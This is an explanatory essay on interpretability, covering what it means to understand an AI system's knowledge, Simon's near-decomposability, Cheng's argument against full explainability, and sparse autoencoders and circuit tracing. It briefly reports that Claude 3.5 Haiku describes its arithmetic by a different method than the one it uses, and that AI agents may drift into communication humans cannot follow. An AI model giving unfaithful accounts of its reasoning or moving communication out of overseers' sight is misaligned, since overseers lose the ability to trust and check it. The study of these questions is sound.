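# Can People Understand What Highly Capable AI Systems Know?

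## What it means to understand what a machine knows

Interpretability is the study of what AI systems have learned and why they behave as they do. The field exists because engineers design the procedure by which a system learns from data, but they do not write the knowledge that results, and for the most part they cannot read it afterwards. As *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Whether people can understand that knowledge as systems grow more capable is an open question, and it is harder to settle because "understand" can mean several things.

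Many household robots run on vision-language-action models, learned systems that take in camera images and an instruction and put out movements. According to *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a review of the technology, many of these models can break a vague command such as "clean the kitchen" into concrete steps. Suppose that a robot cleaning a kitchen moves a cup from the edge of the counter to the middle. Its owner asks why, and the robot answers that the cup could have fallen, which is sensible and may well be true. Now suppose the owner asks how the robot knows general facts about kitchens, such as that cups break or that a pan on the stove may be hot. Neither the robot nor the engineers who trained it can give as good an answer. The robot clearly has this knowledge, since it acts on it in kitchens it has never been in, but nobody can locate it in the model and read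 it out.

### Where the knowledge sits

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts generative AI with ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. But when a generative AI system summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it uses one word rather than another. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built".

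The growing happens in a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training fixes one set of numbers, the weights. When an input arrives, the network uses the weights to compute a second set of numbers, the activations, and from these its output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing claims about the insides of networks, gives a minimal example: the input X produces activations H₁ = f₁(X), these produce further activations H₂ = f₂(H₁), and these produce the output Y = f₃(H₂). The weights sit inside f₁, f₂ and f₃ and stay the same from one input to the next, while H₁ and H₂ differ each time. Nothing in the chain is random. (Chatbots do add some randomness when they pick each word, but only after this computation.)

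A simple example of training is a single unit that receives two numbers, 0.9 for how near a cup is to the edge and 0.2 for how full it is, with weights of 2 and −1. The unit multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, which gives an activation of 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.6. If the training example gives 2.0 as the right answer, the training procedure works out which direction of change in each weight would shrink the error, and moves the weight a small step that way. Here the weights might change to 2.07 and −0.98, which raises the activation to about 1.67. Training a large model repeats this process with billions of weights and an enormous amount of data, and nobody decides what a given weight should mean. A real network would also receive pixels instead of an input labeled "nearness to the edge", so whatever represents nearness has to form during training.

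Language models, and many robot models that build on them, use a design called the transformer. It turns each piece of the input into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from one position in the input to another, and another block processes the list at each position. Each component adds its result to the list instead of overwriting it, so Barez and colleagues write the list after any layer as the starting list plus everything the components have added so far.

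A machine's knowledge that cups break exists only as a tendency of many weights, acting together, to produce certain activations when a cup comes into view. The same weights also contribute to much else. A pattern of activations can still represent something. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three conditions for this from the philosopher Harding: the pattern carries information about some property, the rest of the network uses that information, and the pattern can be wrong. A pattern for "near the edge" would strengthen as the cup approaches the edge and would influence the arm. It might also strengthen by mistake for a cup printed on a tablecloth. Researchers call such patterns features, and they call a connected set of parts that carries out one task a circuit.

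Anyone who has a neural network's file can read every weight and recompute every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for analysing an information-processing machine: what it computes and why, the procedure it follows, and the physical workings that carry out the procedure. People have a complete description of the lowest level, which for a neural network is matrix multiplication on a chip, but they lack descriptions of the other two.

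### Four things a person might understand

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defines understanding a domain as having a mental model that captures its structure and so helps to predict and compress its data. The more accurate and compressed the model, the deeper the understanding. This explains why a complete printout of an AI system's weights does not amount to understanding. The printout allows perfect prediction, given enough time and patience, but it compresses nothing.

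With this in mind, the robot's owner could be trying to understand any of the following:

- One conclusion, meaning a single output of the system: an answer, a decision, an action or a proved statement. Why did the robot move this cup?
- One part, meaning any component that does a distinguishable job, such as a program module, a group of weights, an attention head or a stored skill. If some component estimates distances to edges, what does it respond to?
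- The combining mechanism, meaning whatever decides which parts act together on a given input and how their outputs merge. Why did the distance estimate, the knowledge that cups break and the skill of gripping come together here, and which parts would come together for a knife?
- The whole body of knowledge, meaning everything the robot has learned about kitchens, including whatever would only show itself in a kitchen that nobody has tried yet.

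Success with one of these may not carry over to another. An engineer could explain a thousand of the robot's movements and still have no general account of how it selects the parts for the next one. The combining mechanism can also cause confusion. In a transformer, the general recipe for combining is public and fits in a few lines of algebra, but people lack an account of what it does with a particular set of weights.

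A model's whole body of knowledge is too large for anyone to read through. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and believed even a small model might hold a billion or more. Understanding at that scale has to mean one of two quite different things, either having a much shorter description that still predicts well or being able to look up and follow any given piece on demand.

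It also matters who is supposed to understand the system. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives the example of an intelligence service that understands something as an organisation, although its files, algorithms and clerks each hold only a piece of the model. The people who study an AI system could understand it collectively in the same way. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct grasp, where a person can reconstruct and defend an argument unaided, from warranted deference, where the person knows what role the argument plays and has good grounds to trust those who grasp it. If understanding required one person to know everything about a system, nobody would understand a modern airliner. A fair standard probably has to allow some deference, provided that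 it ultimately rests on someone who has direct grasp.

### Explaining a conclusion and checking it

Explaining a conclusion means saying what led the system to it, which is different from checking whether it is right. Someone who knows nothing about robots can look at the counter and see whether the cup stood near the edge, but not whether that was why the robot moved it. The robot might move every cup to the middle, and its remark about falling might just be a plausible thing to say afterwards. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the conclusion.

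An explanation can describe a model accurately even when what the model has learned is unsafe to act on. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes a model that predicted a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The model summed 56 components, and a doctor could inspect the contribution of each. One of them lowered the predicted risk for patients with a history of asthma, which is the opposite of what any physician would expect. When the researchers went back to the data, they concluded that asthma patients had probably done better because they received prompt and aggressive treatment. The model would have dangerously underestimated the risk for an asthmatic who had not had such treatment. It had been highly accurate on its test data, so the usual check had missed a fault that was obvious once a doctor read the explanation.

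Mathematics supplies the reverse case, since a computer can check every step of a proof that no person has followed.

People easily confuse understanding an answer with the answer being correct. Weld and Bansal cite the psychologist Koehler's finding that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true. They also cite Lombrozo's finding that people preferred explanations with a single clause to longer ones, even when the longer ones were more probable. An AI system that gives fluent, simple reasons will therefore seem both understood and correct, whether or not it is either.

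### Tests of understanding

A feeling of having understood is therefore poor evidence, and researchers have proposed tests that do not depend on it.

The most direct test of understanding is whether a person can predict what the system will do on new inputs. Barez and colleagues measure this by showing people an explanation, having them predict the system's behaviour on unseen cases, and subtracting the success rate of people who had no explanation. The subtraction matters because many outputs are easy to guess. If people predict a robot's movements correctly 70% of the time without an explanation and 75% with one, the explanation has added five percentage points. Weld and Bansal prefer a "what-if" test, in which people predict how a change in the input would change the output. They point out that this test is easier to pass, because someone who can predict every output can also predict every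 change, but not the other way round.

People can predict much of a system's behavior without knowing how it works inside, as a dog owner can with a dog without any neuroscience. Two networks can behave identically on every test while one relies on sound regularities and the other on brittle shortcuts. A stricter test of understanding is to predict the effect of a change inside the system. Researchers can set a unit to zero, replace a group of units with a simpler calculation, or copy an activation from one run into another. Someone who claims to know what a part does should be able to predict the effect of changing it.

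Barez and colleagues score such experiments for necessity and sufficiency. Suppose a robot safely places 90 of 100 cups. When the part of its network thought to detect edges is disabled, it places 18, so the part's necessity is 1 − 18/90, or 0.8. When that part is left running and the rest of the network is held at neutral values, it places 63, so the part's sufficiency is 63/90, or 0.7. They also check whether the change disturbs other behaviour, since disabling half the network would ruin cup placement too, but we would learn very little from it.

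A person who understands part of a network should also be able to rebuild that part. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* asks that an explanation be "runnable", meaning roughly that one could imagine turning it into a working program. To test the rebuilt version, an experimenter puts it in place of the original and measures how much performance survives. Suppose the network's error is 2.0 when intact, 5.0 with the part disabled and 2.6 with the replacement. Disabling the part raised the error by 3.0 points, and the replacement reverses 2.4 of them, or 80%. Barez and colleagues warn that even a replacement with a high score can produce the right numbers but compute them differently from the network.

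The remaining test is whether people can use the knowledge themselves. The philosopher Catherine Elgin, whose definition Barrett and colleagues adopt, holds that understanding a topic lets a person make inferences and arguments about it, and perhaps act on it. An engineer might repair an error that would otherwise have remained, and a Go student might play better after studying how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays. This test is the most demanding when applied to the whole body of knowledge, but also the most open to luck and imitation, since a player can copy a good move without knowing why it is good. Barrett and colleagues guard against this by looking beyond performance to whether a person can reason about a subject, explain it, predict how it behaves under change, challenge it, and revise it.

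### The gap in 2026

Barez and colleagues define the "interpretability gap" as the disparity between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. They expect it may widen as models grow. They say current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour, partly because the methods require so much computing. Training one of the main analysis tools on a language model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours on specialised chips and, according to the survey, is intractable for the largest models.

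Models are hard to understand for reasons other than their size. In 2023, researchers published an explanation of the method that networks learn for computing group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Another team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both had missed something. Careful researchers needed three attempts at a narrow mathematical task, so a claim to have fully explained part of a frontier model deserves some suspicion.

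In "A narrowing window to understand AI" (*Science*, June 2026), Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL argue that people should keep enough insight into AI systems for meaningful oversight, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. They do not think this requires understanding every parameter, and they consider partial understanding useful, especially when it exposes a risk early. They see two developments working against this insight. AI systems increasingly design and refine other AI systems, so the results stay visible while the mechanisms become harder to explain, which they call operational opacity. AI agents that communicate with each other may also drift away from human language and reasoning, which they call interactional opacity.

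Horvitz and West propose, among other things, that systems which contribute to their own development should also produce explanations that people can examine. This would help only if the explanations were faithful, and readers would need an independent way to check that they were. Horvitz and West also raise the possibility that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

Others are more hopeful about interpretability. In 2025 Amodei said he would bet strongly that it will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, though he worried that such AI might arrive first. Barez and colleagues describe the present limits of mechanistic analysis as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. But Amodei's forecast covers only diagnosis, so a scan that reliably caught deception or a hidden flaw would fulfill it, even if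 nobody could yet explain how the model knows about kitchens.

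## The argument that conclusions can be explained but the mechanism cannot

According to one argument, people will always be able to find out why a capable robot moved a particular cup, but they will never be able to explain how it puts its knowledge of kitchens together. The claims behind this argument come from different writers on robots, programs and human minds. Combined, they run as follows:

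1. The system holds its knowledge in many parts.
2. The parts keep changing as the system learns.
3. Each new problem draws on its own combination of parts.
4. People can hold only a few things in mind at once.
5. So there is no lasting account of the combining mechanism that is small enough for a person to grasp.
6. People can still explain each single conclusion, because it involves only a few of the parts.

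Neither line 5, the pessimistic claim, nor line 6, the optimistic claim, follows from the first four lines alone. The pessimistic claim holds only if the combinations are too irregular for a short rule to cover. The optimistic claim holds only if each conclusion involves just a few parts, which none of the premises guarantees.

### Where the premises come from

Some robots fit the first two premises by design. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) reviews robots that add to their own knowledge. It describes ontologies, which are structured catalogues of the things in a robot's world and how they relate. The pieces of knowledge in an ontology are often independent, so engineers can reuse them in new settings. One system in the review has a "diagnostic" layer that creates new general knowledge and adds possible causes of failure to the robot's models of its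 own actions. If such a robot dropped a wet glass, it might add wetness to the reasons a grip can fail.

Jonathan Mugan argued in The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* (2021) that programmers cannot anticipate every situation, because situations are combinations of an almost endless stock of pieces. A strong AI system would therefore have to "dynamically compose pieces to fit the situation", as a distant ancestor did by tying a rock to a stick to hit something hard. Mugan did not infer that people would be unable to follow how the system does this. He pointed out that researchers with access to the inside of an AI system can count its models, record how often and in how many kinds of situation it uses each one, and check whether models that often go together are linked. Those records would be a first step towards explaining how the system combines its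 models.

As recently as 2019, such an account was missing even for systems that people design. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) listed "foundational principles for combining modular AI capabilities and skills" among the priorities for future research.

The premise about human memory usually rests on the psychologist George Miller's "magical number seven". *The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) explains, without endorsing the idea, that someone who hears a list of nonsense syllables once can repeat about seven of them. This limit applies to immediate recall of unfamiliar, unrelated items, which is very different from studying a robot for a year as an engineer with notes, diagrams and colleagues. Miller's limit counts against an account made of many unrelated items, but not against a long account whose parts are connected.

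Some robots can already explain single steps. *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (2020) describes a robot that arranges objects on a table. When asked why it wants to pick up the blue block first, it answers that it has to put the ball on the orange block, which is under the blue block. When asked afterwards why it left a toy pig alone, it answers that the pig has nothing to do with the goal. The robot can give these answers because it plans with explicit logical statements, but the paper warns that a robot's decisions become hard to explain once it combines such reasoning with deep learning.

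Weld and Bansal describe a similar split in robots that plan by searching through possible sequences of actions. A person can check a short plan by reading it, but a large search could overwhelm anyone. They suggest explaining such a search one choice at a time. Their view is close to the argument's two claims, but they treat the overload as a practical problem and do not say that a good summary is impossible.

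### How much the number of combinations matters

Suppose the kitchen robot has 100 parts and uses five of them on each problem. The number of possible sets of five is (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), or 75,287,520. Someone looking at one set per second, day and night, would need about 2.4 years to see them all, and by then the robot would have learned new things. This seems to show that the pessimistic claim is right.

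The number of possible combinations is weak evidence that the mechanism can't be explained, because nobody has to examine every combination if the parts combine in a regular way. Suppose a system has 100 parts, and each active part pushes a robot towards or away from moving a cup. "Near the edge" contributes 3 and "breakable" contributes 2. If the contributions simply add, a breakable cup near the edge scores 5, and 100 numbers describe the whole system. If that cup scores 9 instead, the two parts have an interaction of 4, which is their joint effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. There are 4,950 pairs of parts, so a system with an interaction for every pair takes 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 numbers to describe. In the worst case, every possible set of parts has its own effect that nobody could work out from the other sets, and the description takes 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10³⁰.

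| How the parts combine | Numbers needed | Reading time at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| Each part adds its own effect | 100 | Under 2 minutes |
| Each pair also has an interaction | 5,050 | 84 minutes |
| Every set of five has its own effect | 75,287,520 | 2.4 years |
| Every set of any size has its own effect | About 10³⁰ | About 4 × 10²² years |

Even the bottom row does not prove that a system is beyond understanding. If the robot chimed whenever an odd number of its parts was active, writing this behaviour as a sum of effects and interactions would require a term for every possible group of parts, about 10³⁰ in all, but the rule fits in one sentence. A person could read 5,050 numbers with no pattern to them in less than an hour and a half and understand the system no better. Understanding depends on the length of the shortest description a person can use, and the number of combinations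 does not determine that length.

The problem is harder in real models because they have so many features. Anthropic found 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet. If their effects only added up, reading them at one per second would take almost a year. If every pair also interacted, there would be about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ interactions to read, which would take 14 million years. So even if features interacted only in pairs, a person could understand the mechanism only if nearly all pairs had negligible interactions or the interactions followed some general rule.

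### Simon, Minsky and Fodor on systems of many parts

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave reasons to expect that most pairs would not matter. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a complex system as one with many parts "that interact in a nonsimple way", so that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction cannot easily predict what the whole will do. Simon argued that many such systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that they divide into subsystems with strong interactions inside each one and weak interactions between them.

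His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. At first the temperature differs from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ from each other. Several days later the whole building is at almost one temperature. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to track later changes, so a building with ten rooms of ten cubicles needs ten thermometers instead of a hundred. More generally, the subsystems behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long run each depends on the others only through totals or averages.

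Simon thought nature would favour such systems because they are quicker to build. He compared two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, and the other builds each watch in a single run. When a phone call interrupts either of them, the unfinished assembly falls apart. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Simon calculated that the watchmaker without subassemblies would need about 4,000 times as long per watch.

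It is unclear whether this reasoning carries over to neural networks, since training adjusts all the weights together rather than assembling a network from finished pieces. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, argue that no mainstream training method reliably produces a modular, hierarchical structure. In the networks they describe, each neuron responds nonlinearly to hundreds or thousands of inputs. They think people could reasonably ask for systems that are comprehensible at higher levels of abstraction, or within each layer, even if not everywhere at once.

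Simon noted an exception that resembles a transformer. In an economy, most industries deal mainly with a few others, but consumers have strong links to nearly all of them. Similarly, the components of a transformer all read from and add to the same running lists of numbers. Others have questioned how widely Simon's picture applies. *Simon on complexity* (2013) judges his account of social systems incomplete by the standards of later complexity theory, and Konrad Hinsen writes on his blog that the architecture Simon described is not common even in software.

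Simon wrote that if important systems exist that are complex without being hierarchical, they may largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because following them would take more memory and calculation than people can manage. This is an early form of the pessimistic claim, and unlike the six-line argument, it includes an explicit condition, that the systems are not hierarchical. Simon did not try to settle whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical or it looks hierarchical to them because they miss the parts that are not.

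He also replied to the premise that the parts keep changing. A scientist can often replace a record of how a system changes with a law that generates the changes. For example, a ball rolling down a slope covers 1, 3, 5 and 7 units of distance in successive equal intervals of time, and the fixed rule "add 2" generates each distance from the last. So even if the parts change too much for any list of them to last, a lasting account of how the system selects and combines them may still be possible.

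The AI researcher Marvin Minsky expected the connections to be much less tidy. In *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology*, Minsky (1977) outlined a theory he was developing with Seymour Papert, in which the mind is a society of very simple, communicating "agents". *Examining the Society of Mind*, a later commentary, cautions that these agents are far more specialised than people in a human society. In the prologue to his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky apologised that his explanations rarely run in straight lines. He suspected that the mind itself was the reason, since much of its power seems to come from "the messy ways its agents cross-connect". A late section of the book, *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, attributes intelligence to diversity rather than to "any single, perfect principle".

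Minsky still recommended trying to understand minds, by starting with a rough sketch, accepting that some of it would be wrong, and correcting it as the details came in. But his theory undermines the hope that a system could simply report how it works. Closer to Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind* quotes him as saying of the brain that "there's no place that knows everything". If a robot resembles a brain in this respect, the part that produces its answers has no overview of the rest.

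The philosopher Jerry Fodor was more pessimistic about explaining higher thought, which can draw on anything a person knows. He contrasted it with modules, which use only their own information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem to differ in length because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look different to a viewer who knows they are equal. The part of the mind that judges length evidently has no access to that knowledge. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) argued that scientists can make progress on perception because its modules are closed off, so they can study one without a theory of the whole mind. Higher thought combines information from very different subjects, and he considered it, like scientific discovery, deeply mysterious.

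Researchers seem to have taken the easier path. *On Fodor's First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science* (Murphy, 2019) reports that much of the work after Fodor's book focused on the modules. But not everyone accepts the division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* reports that Sperber and Carruthers, who use a looser notion of a module, hold that the mind is entirely modular.

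Fodor's argument is about people, but his distinction between having many parts and letting any part influence any other matters for machines too. He treated his argument as separate from the thesis that human minds have built-in limits on what they can know. Higher thought could be hard to study because of how it works, even for investigators with unlimited memories.

### Cheng's proof from expert systems

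Fodor had no patience with the idea that thinking consists of many special-purpose routines, among which he counted expert systems. He called them "jumped-up habits". An expert system is a program of hand-written rules. In the 1980s, programmers interviewed specialists and turned what they heard into statements such as "IF an object is glass AND it stands near an edge THEN move it inward". Quan Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, uses the failure of these programs to argue that nobody can fully explain a large language model. The proof is by contradiction:

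1. Assume that people can fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models, as forty years of experience have shown.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the assumption.

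From this Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly the ones that readable rules cannot capture.

The fourth step is the weak one, because the forty years of experience concern only rule sets that people wrote by hand, mostly from what experts could say in interviews. The proof requires every possible set of readable rules to be weaker than a language model, including those that nobody has written and those that a computer might extract from a trained network. Astronomers spent many centuries predicting the position of Mars with elaborate, inaccurate schemes before Kepler found that it moves in an ellipse, so a long failure to find the right rule may show only that it is hard to find.

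The program that runs a language model, together with its weights, is a set of rules that matches the model exactly. Computers store each weight with a limited number of digits and process it by fixed instructions, so someone with enough time could write out the program and weights as IF-THEN statements. Each statement would be readable, but no one could understand them all together. Cheng could still claim that no set of rules short enough for people to understand can match a language model. That may well be true, but it depends on how regular the model is, and the history of expert systems provides only indirect evidence about that.

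Cheng comes close to conceding this in a discussion of Cook Ding, the butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* who carves an ox with perfect skill. The best cut depends on the angle of the wrist, the gap between the bones, the direction of the muscle, the wear on the blade and several other things, which all affect one another. Cheng allows that a thick enough manual could in theory list every case, but says nobody could write it in practice. With seven such quantities and ten settings for each, the manual would have ten million entries. An apprentice couldn't use a table that size, but might be able to use a formula.

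Cheng's deeper reason for doubting that such a formula exists is that human thought and language work with separate concepts, while a language model or a skilled hand involves many continuous quantities that influence each other at once. Describing those quantities with separate concepts is like copying an oil painting in mosaic tiles. But continuity and mutual influence do not by themselves make a system indescribable. Simon's building is also a continuous system in which everything eventually affects everything else, and physicists describe it with a short equation for heat flow.

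Even a sound version of the proof would not support Cheng's full conclusion. It would show that readable rules cannot capture some of a model's capabilities, but not that these are the same as the valuable ones. Cheng acknowledges that expert systems succeeded in some narrow fields, so at least some capabilities are both valuable and explainable.

Cheng also argues against three other ways of getting an explanation. Cheng claims that a model cannot fully explain itself because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but that theorem limits what a formal system can prove, which is different from describing how a network works. If a larger model explained a smaller one, Cheng objects, people would then need an explanation of the larger model. However, people could test the larger model's explanation by changing the smaller model and checking whether the predicted effects followed, without understanding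 the larger one. Finally, Cheng argues that people working with a model would fail because neither can fully explain itself, but they only need to explain the model, which they can do without explaining the human brain.

The failure of expert systems suggests a more modest conclusion, that researchers probably won't get a usable account of a language model, if one exists, just by asking experts or the model itself. Specialists could put only a small part of their knowledge into words, which fits the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". Cheng still recommends interpretability research for building local understanding of causes and for reducing the most dangerous blind spots.

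### Whether an explanation can be both short and complete

Fodor's account of higher thought is also a problem for the optimistic claim. In his example, a chess player chooses a move based on the position, the likely consequences, the opponent's beliefs and whether the player even wants to win. If a robot's decisions depend on what it knows in the same open-ended way, a single conclusion may involve far more than a few parts.

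Suppose that 1,000 parts push the robot towards moving a cup and that their effects simply add up. If five of them supply 90% of the total, an engineer can name those five and leave out little. If all 1,000 push equally hard, any five supply only 0.5%, and naming them would be misleading. The engineer could still give a complete explanation, but it would have to cover all 1,000 parts.

Explanations also leave out whatever made no difference, which is usually harmless. Simon observed that most things are only weakly connected to most other things, so a good description can omit nearly all of those connections. The robot's owner does not need to be told that the colour of the curtains played no role. But something has to determine what is relevant. When the tabletop robot answers that the pig has nothing to do with the goal, its designers can trace that judgement to logical statements, whereas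 in a trained network the combining mechanism makes the pig irrelevant. Someone who asks why these parts acted and not others is asking for part of the account that, according to the pessimistic claim, people cannot have.

People can partly get around this by explaining one occasion without a general theory, much as an investigator can explain a car crash without a theory of traffic. An experimenter might find from a record of the robot's activations that "near the edge" became active just before the grip, and could then suppress that activation to see whether the robot left the cup alone. This would explain why the robot gripped the cup, but the experimenter still would not know what it would do with a knife in the same place.

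Weld and Bansal point out that the right answer also depends on the alternative the questioner has in mind. If asked "Why did you move the cup instead of leaving it?", the robot should say that the cup might have fallen, but "Why did you move it instead of washing it?" needs a different answer. Each answer can be short and true because most of what the robot knows is irrelevant to the question. They also note that a planner can produce a formally correct plan that is still disastrous because it rests on a wrong, unstated assumption. A short explanation of the plan may well omit that assumption, and nobody may think to ask about it.

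### The factual questions

Whether the argument succeeds depends on facts about particular systems:

- How regular are the interactions between parts? If most of them are negligible or follow a common rule, a usable account of the combining mechanism could exist however many combinations there are.
- Does the way a system selects and merges its parts stay the same while the parts change? An account of a stable procedure would outlast the parts it describes.
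- How many parts does a typical conclusion depend on, and how much of the effect comes from the largest few?
- Are the explanations that people receive for single conclusions faithful? An unfaithful one does nothing for the optimistic claim, however short it is.
- How long is the shortest set of readable rules that matches a capable model on the tasks people care about, and how far can notation, software and teamwork extend what people can follow?

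## How one answer is put together from many parts

Experiments can show how regularly a system's parts combine and how many of them a conclusion depends on. Most so far have been on language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce the next token. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so either the model has memorised Austin as the capital of Dallas's state, or some of its parts identify the state as Texas and others use that to find the capital.

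### The running sum

Researchers' name for the list of numbers that a transformer keeps at each token is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the work of one layer as

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

Here r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list after layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is what the attention heads add, and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is what the MLP adds. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the block that contains the neurons. After the last layer, the model rescales the list and multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers to get a score for every token it could produce next.

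Apart from the rescaling, the score for "Austin" is a sum of contributions from every component in every layer, because the list itself is a sum. But each layer computes its contribution from the list that the earlier layers have left, so what one part adds depends on what earlier parts added. This is therefore different from the easiest case in the previous section, where the effects of the parts simply add up.

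Some of this dependence arises in attention. Each attention head gives a score to the current token and every earlier one, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and copies information from those tokens in proportion to their shares. The share of token j is exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ), where sⱼ is that token's score. Three tokens with scores of 3, 1 and 0 get shares of about 84%, 11% and 4%, and raising any one score lowers the other two shares. The model produces its answer at the last word of the Dallas prompt, "is", so attention heads have to carry information from "capital" and "Dallas" to that word.

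The rest arises mainly in the neurons. Suppose a neuron adds up its inputs and passes on only the amount above 3. If "Texas" supplies 2 and "capital" supplies 2, the neuron outputs 1 when both are present and nothing when either is missing.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) shows that no single unit of this kind can detect that two numbers add up to 5. Suppose a unit is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Its inputs for those two sums add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same numbers appear in the same positions. So it must also be active for at least one of the second pair, though neither equals 5. A network needs intermediate parts to solve this problem, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has them, including a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. When people ask the model how it does arithmetic, its explanation describes a different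 method.

### More features than neurons

A typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things, which makes it harder to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. Anthropic researchers studied this in 2022 in models small enough to understand fully.

Two neurons can hold three features, for example, if the features are directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is active, the neurons' activations are (1, 0). To check for a feature, a later layer can multiply the activations by that feature's direction and add the results. This gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, and a threshold at zero removes the negative values. But if the second and third features are active together, the activations are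 (−1, 0), and each of those features comes out at half its true strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and both activations are zero.

Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once. This is usually the case in language, since most sentences have nothing to do with Dallas, rabbits or tax law. Superposition also means that a person who looks at one neuron sees a mixture of features, and has to find the directions that represent them before any become readable.

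### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for those directions. It takes a list of activations x from the model and computes a much longer list of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the W and b terms. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the features, as x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre. In its simplest form, training minimises this loss:

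L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, weighted by λ. If λ is 0.1, a description with two active features, a total strength of 3 and a squared error of 0.5 gives a sum of 0.8. One with ten active features, a total strength of 9 and a squared error of 0.1 gives 1.0. Training minimises this sum, so it favours the shorter, less accurate description. People then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

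Whatever part of the model's activity the features fail to rebuild remains as an error that nobody can interpret. The features may also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues, who used a close relative of the autoencoder, wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would have been active on all twelve, but no single feature was. In other cases, a specific feature takes over part of what a general one should cover, which can leave a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

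Labels can also mislead. The researchers could check arithmetic features against every pair of two-digit numbers, and this showed that they had made many mistakes when labelling features from example texts alone. They expected labels to be worse in vaguer subjects, such as the different ways of refusing a request.

Some researchers doubt that autoencoders are needed. Arora and colleagues compared autoencoder features with plain neurons, measured inside the MLP before it mixes their outputs. They studied how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, and found that descriptions using neurons were about as short and faithful as those using autoencoder features. Neurons also leave no rebuilding error, because they are the model's own parts.

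### Tracing which features caused which

Even a perfect autoencoder would show only which features are present at each layer, not how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used transcoders. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features represent the computation itself. In their "cross-layer" version, a feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. On one prompt about capitals, this shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3, because single features replaced chains of near-identical ones. But such a chain may really exist in the model, and the simpler description would then leave it out.

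Researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for every MLP. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts, though the researchers had left out the easiest prompts. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at a typical token, and its reconstruction error was about 22%.

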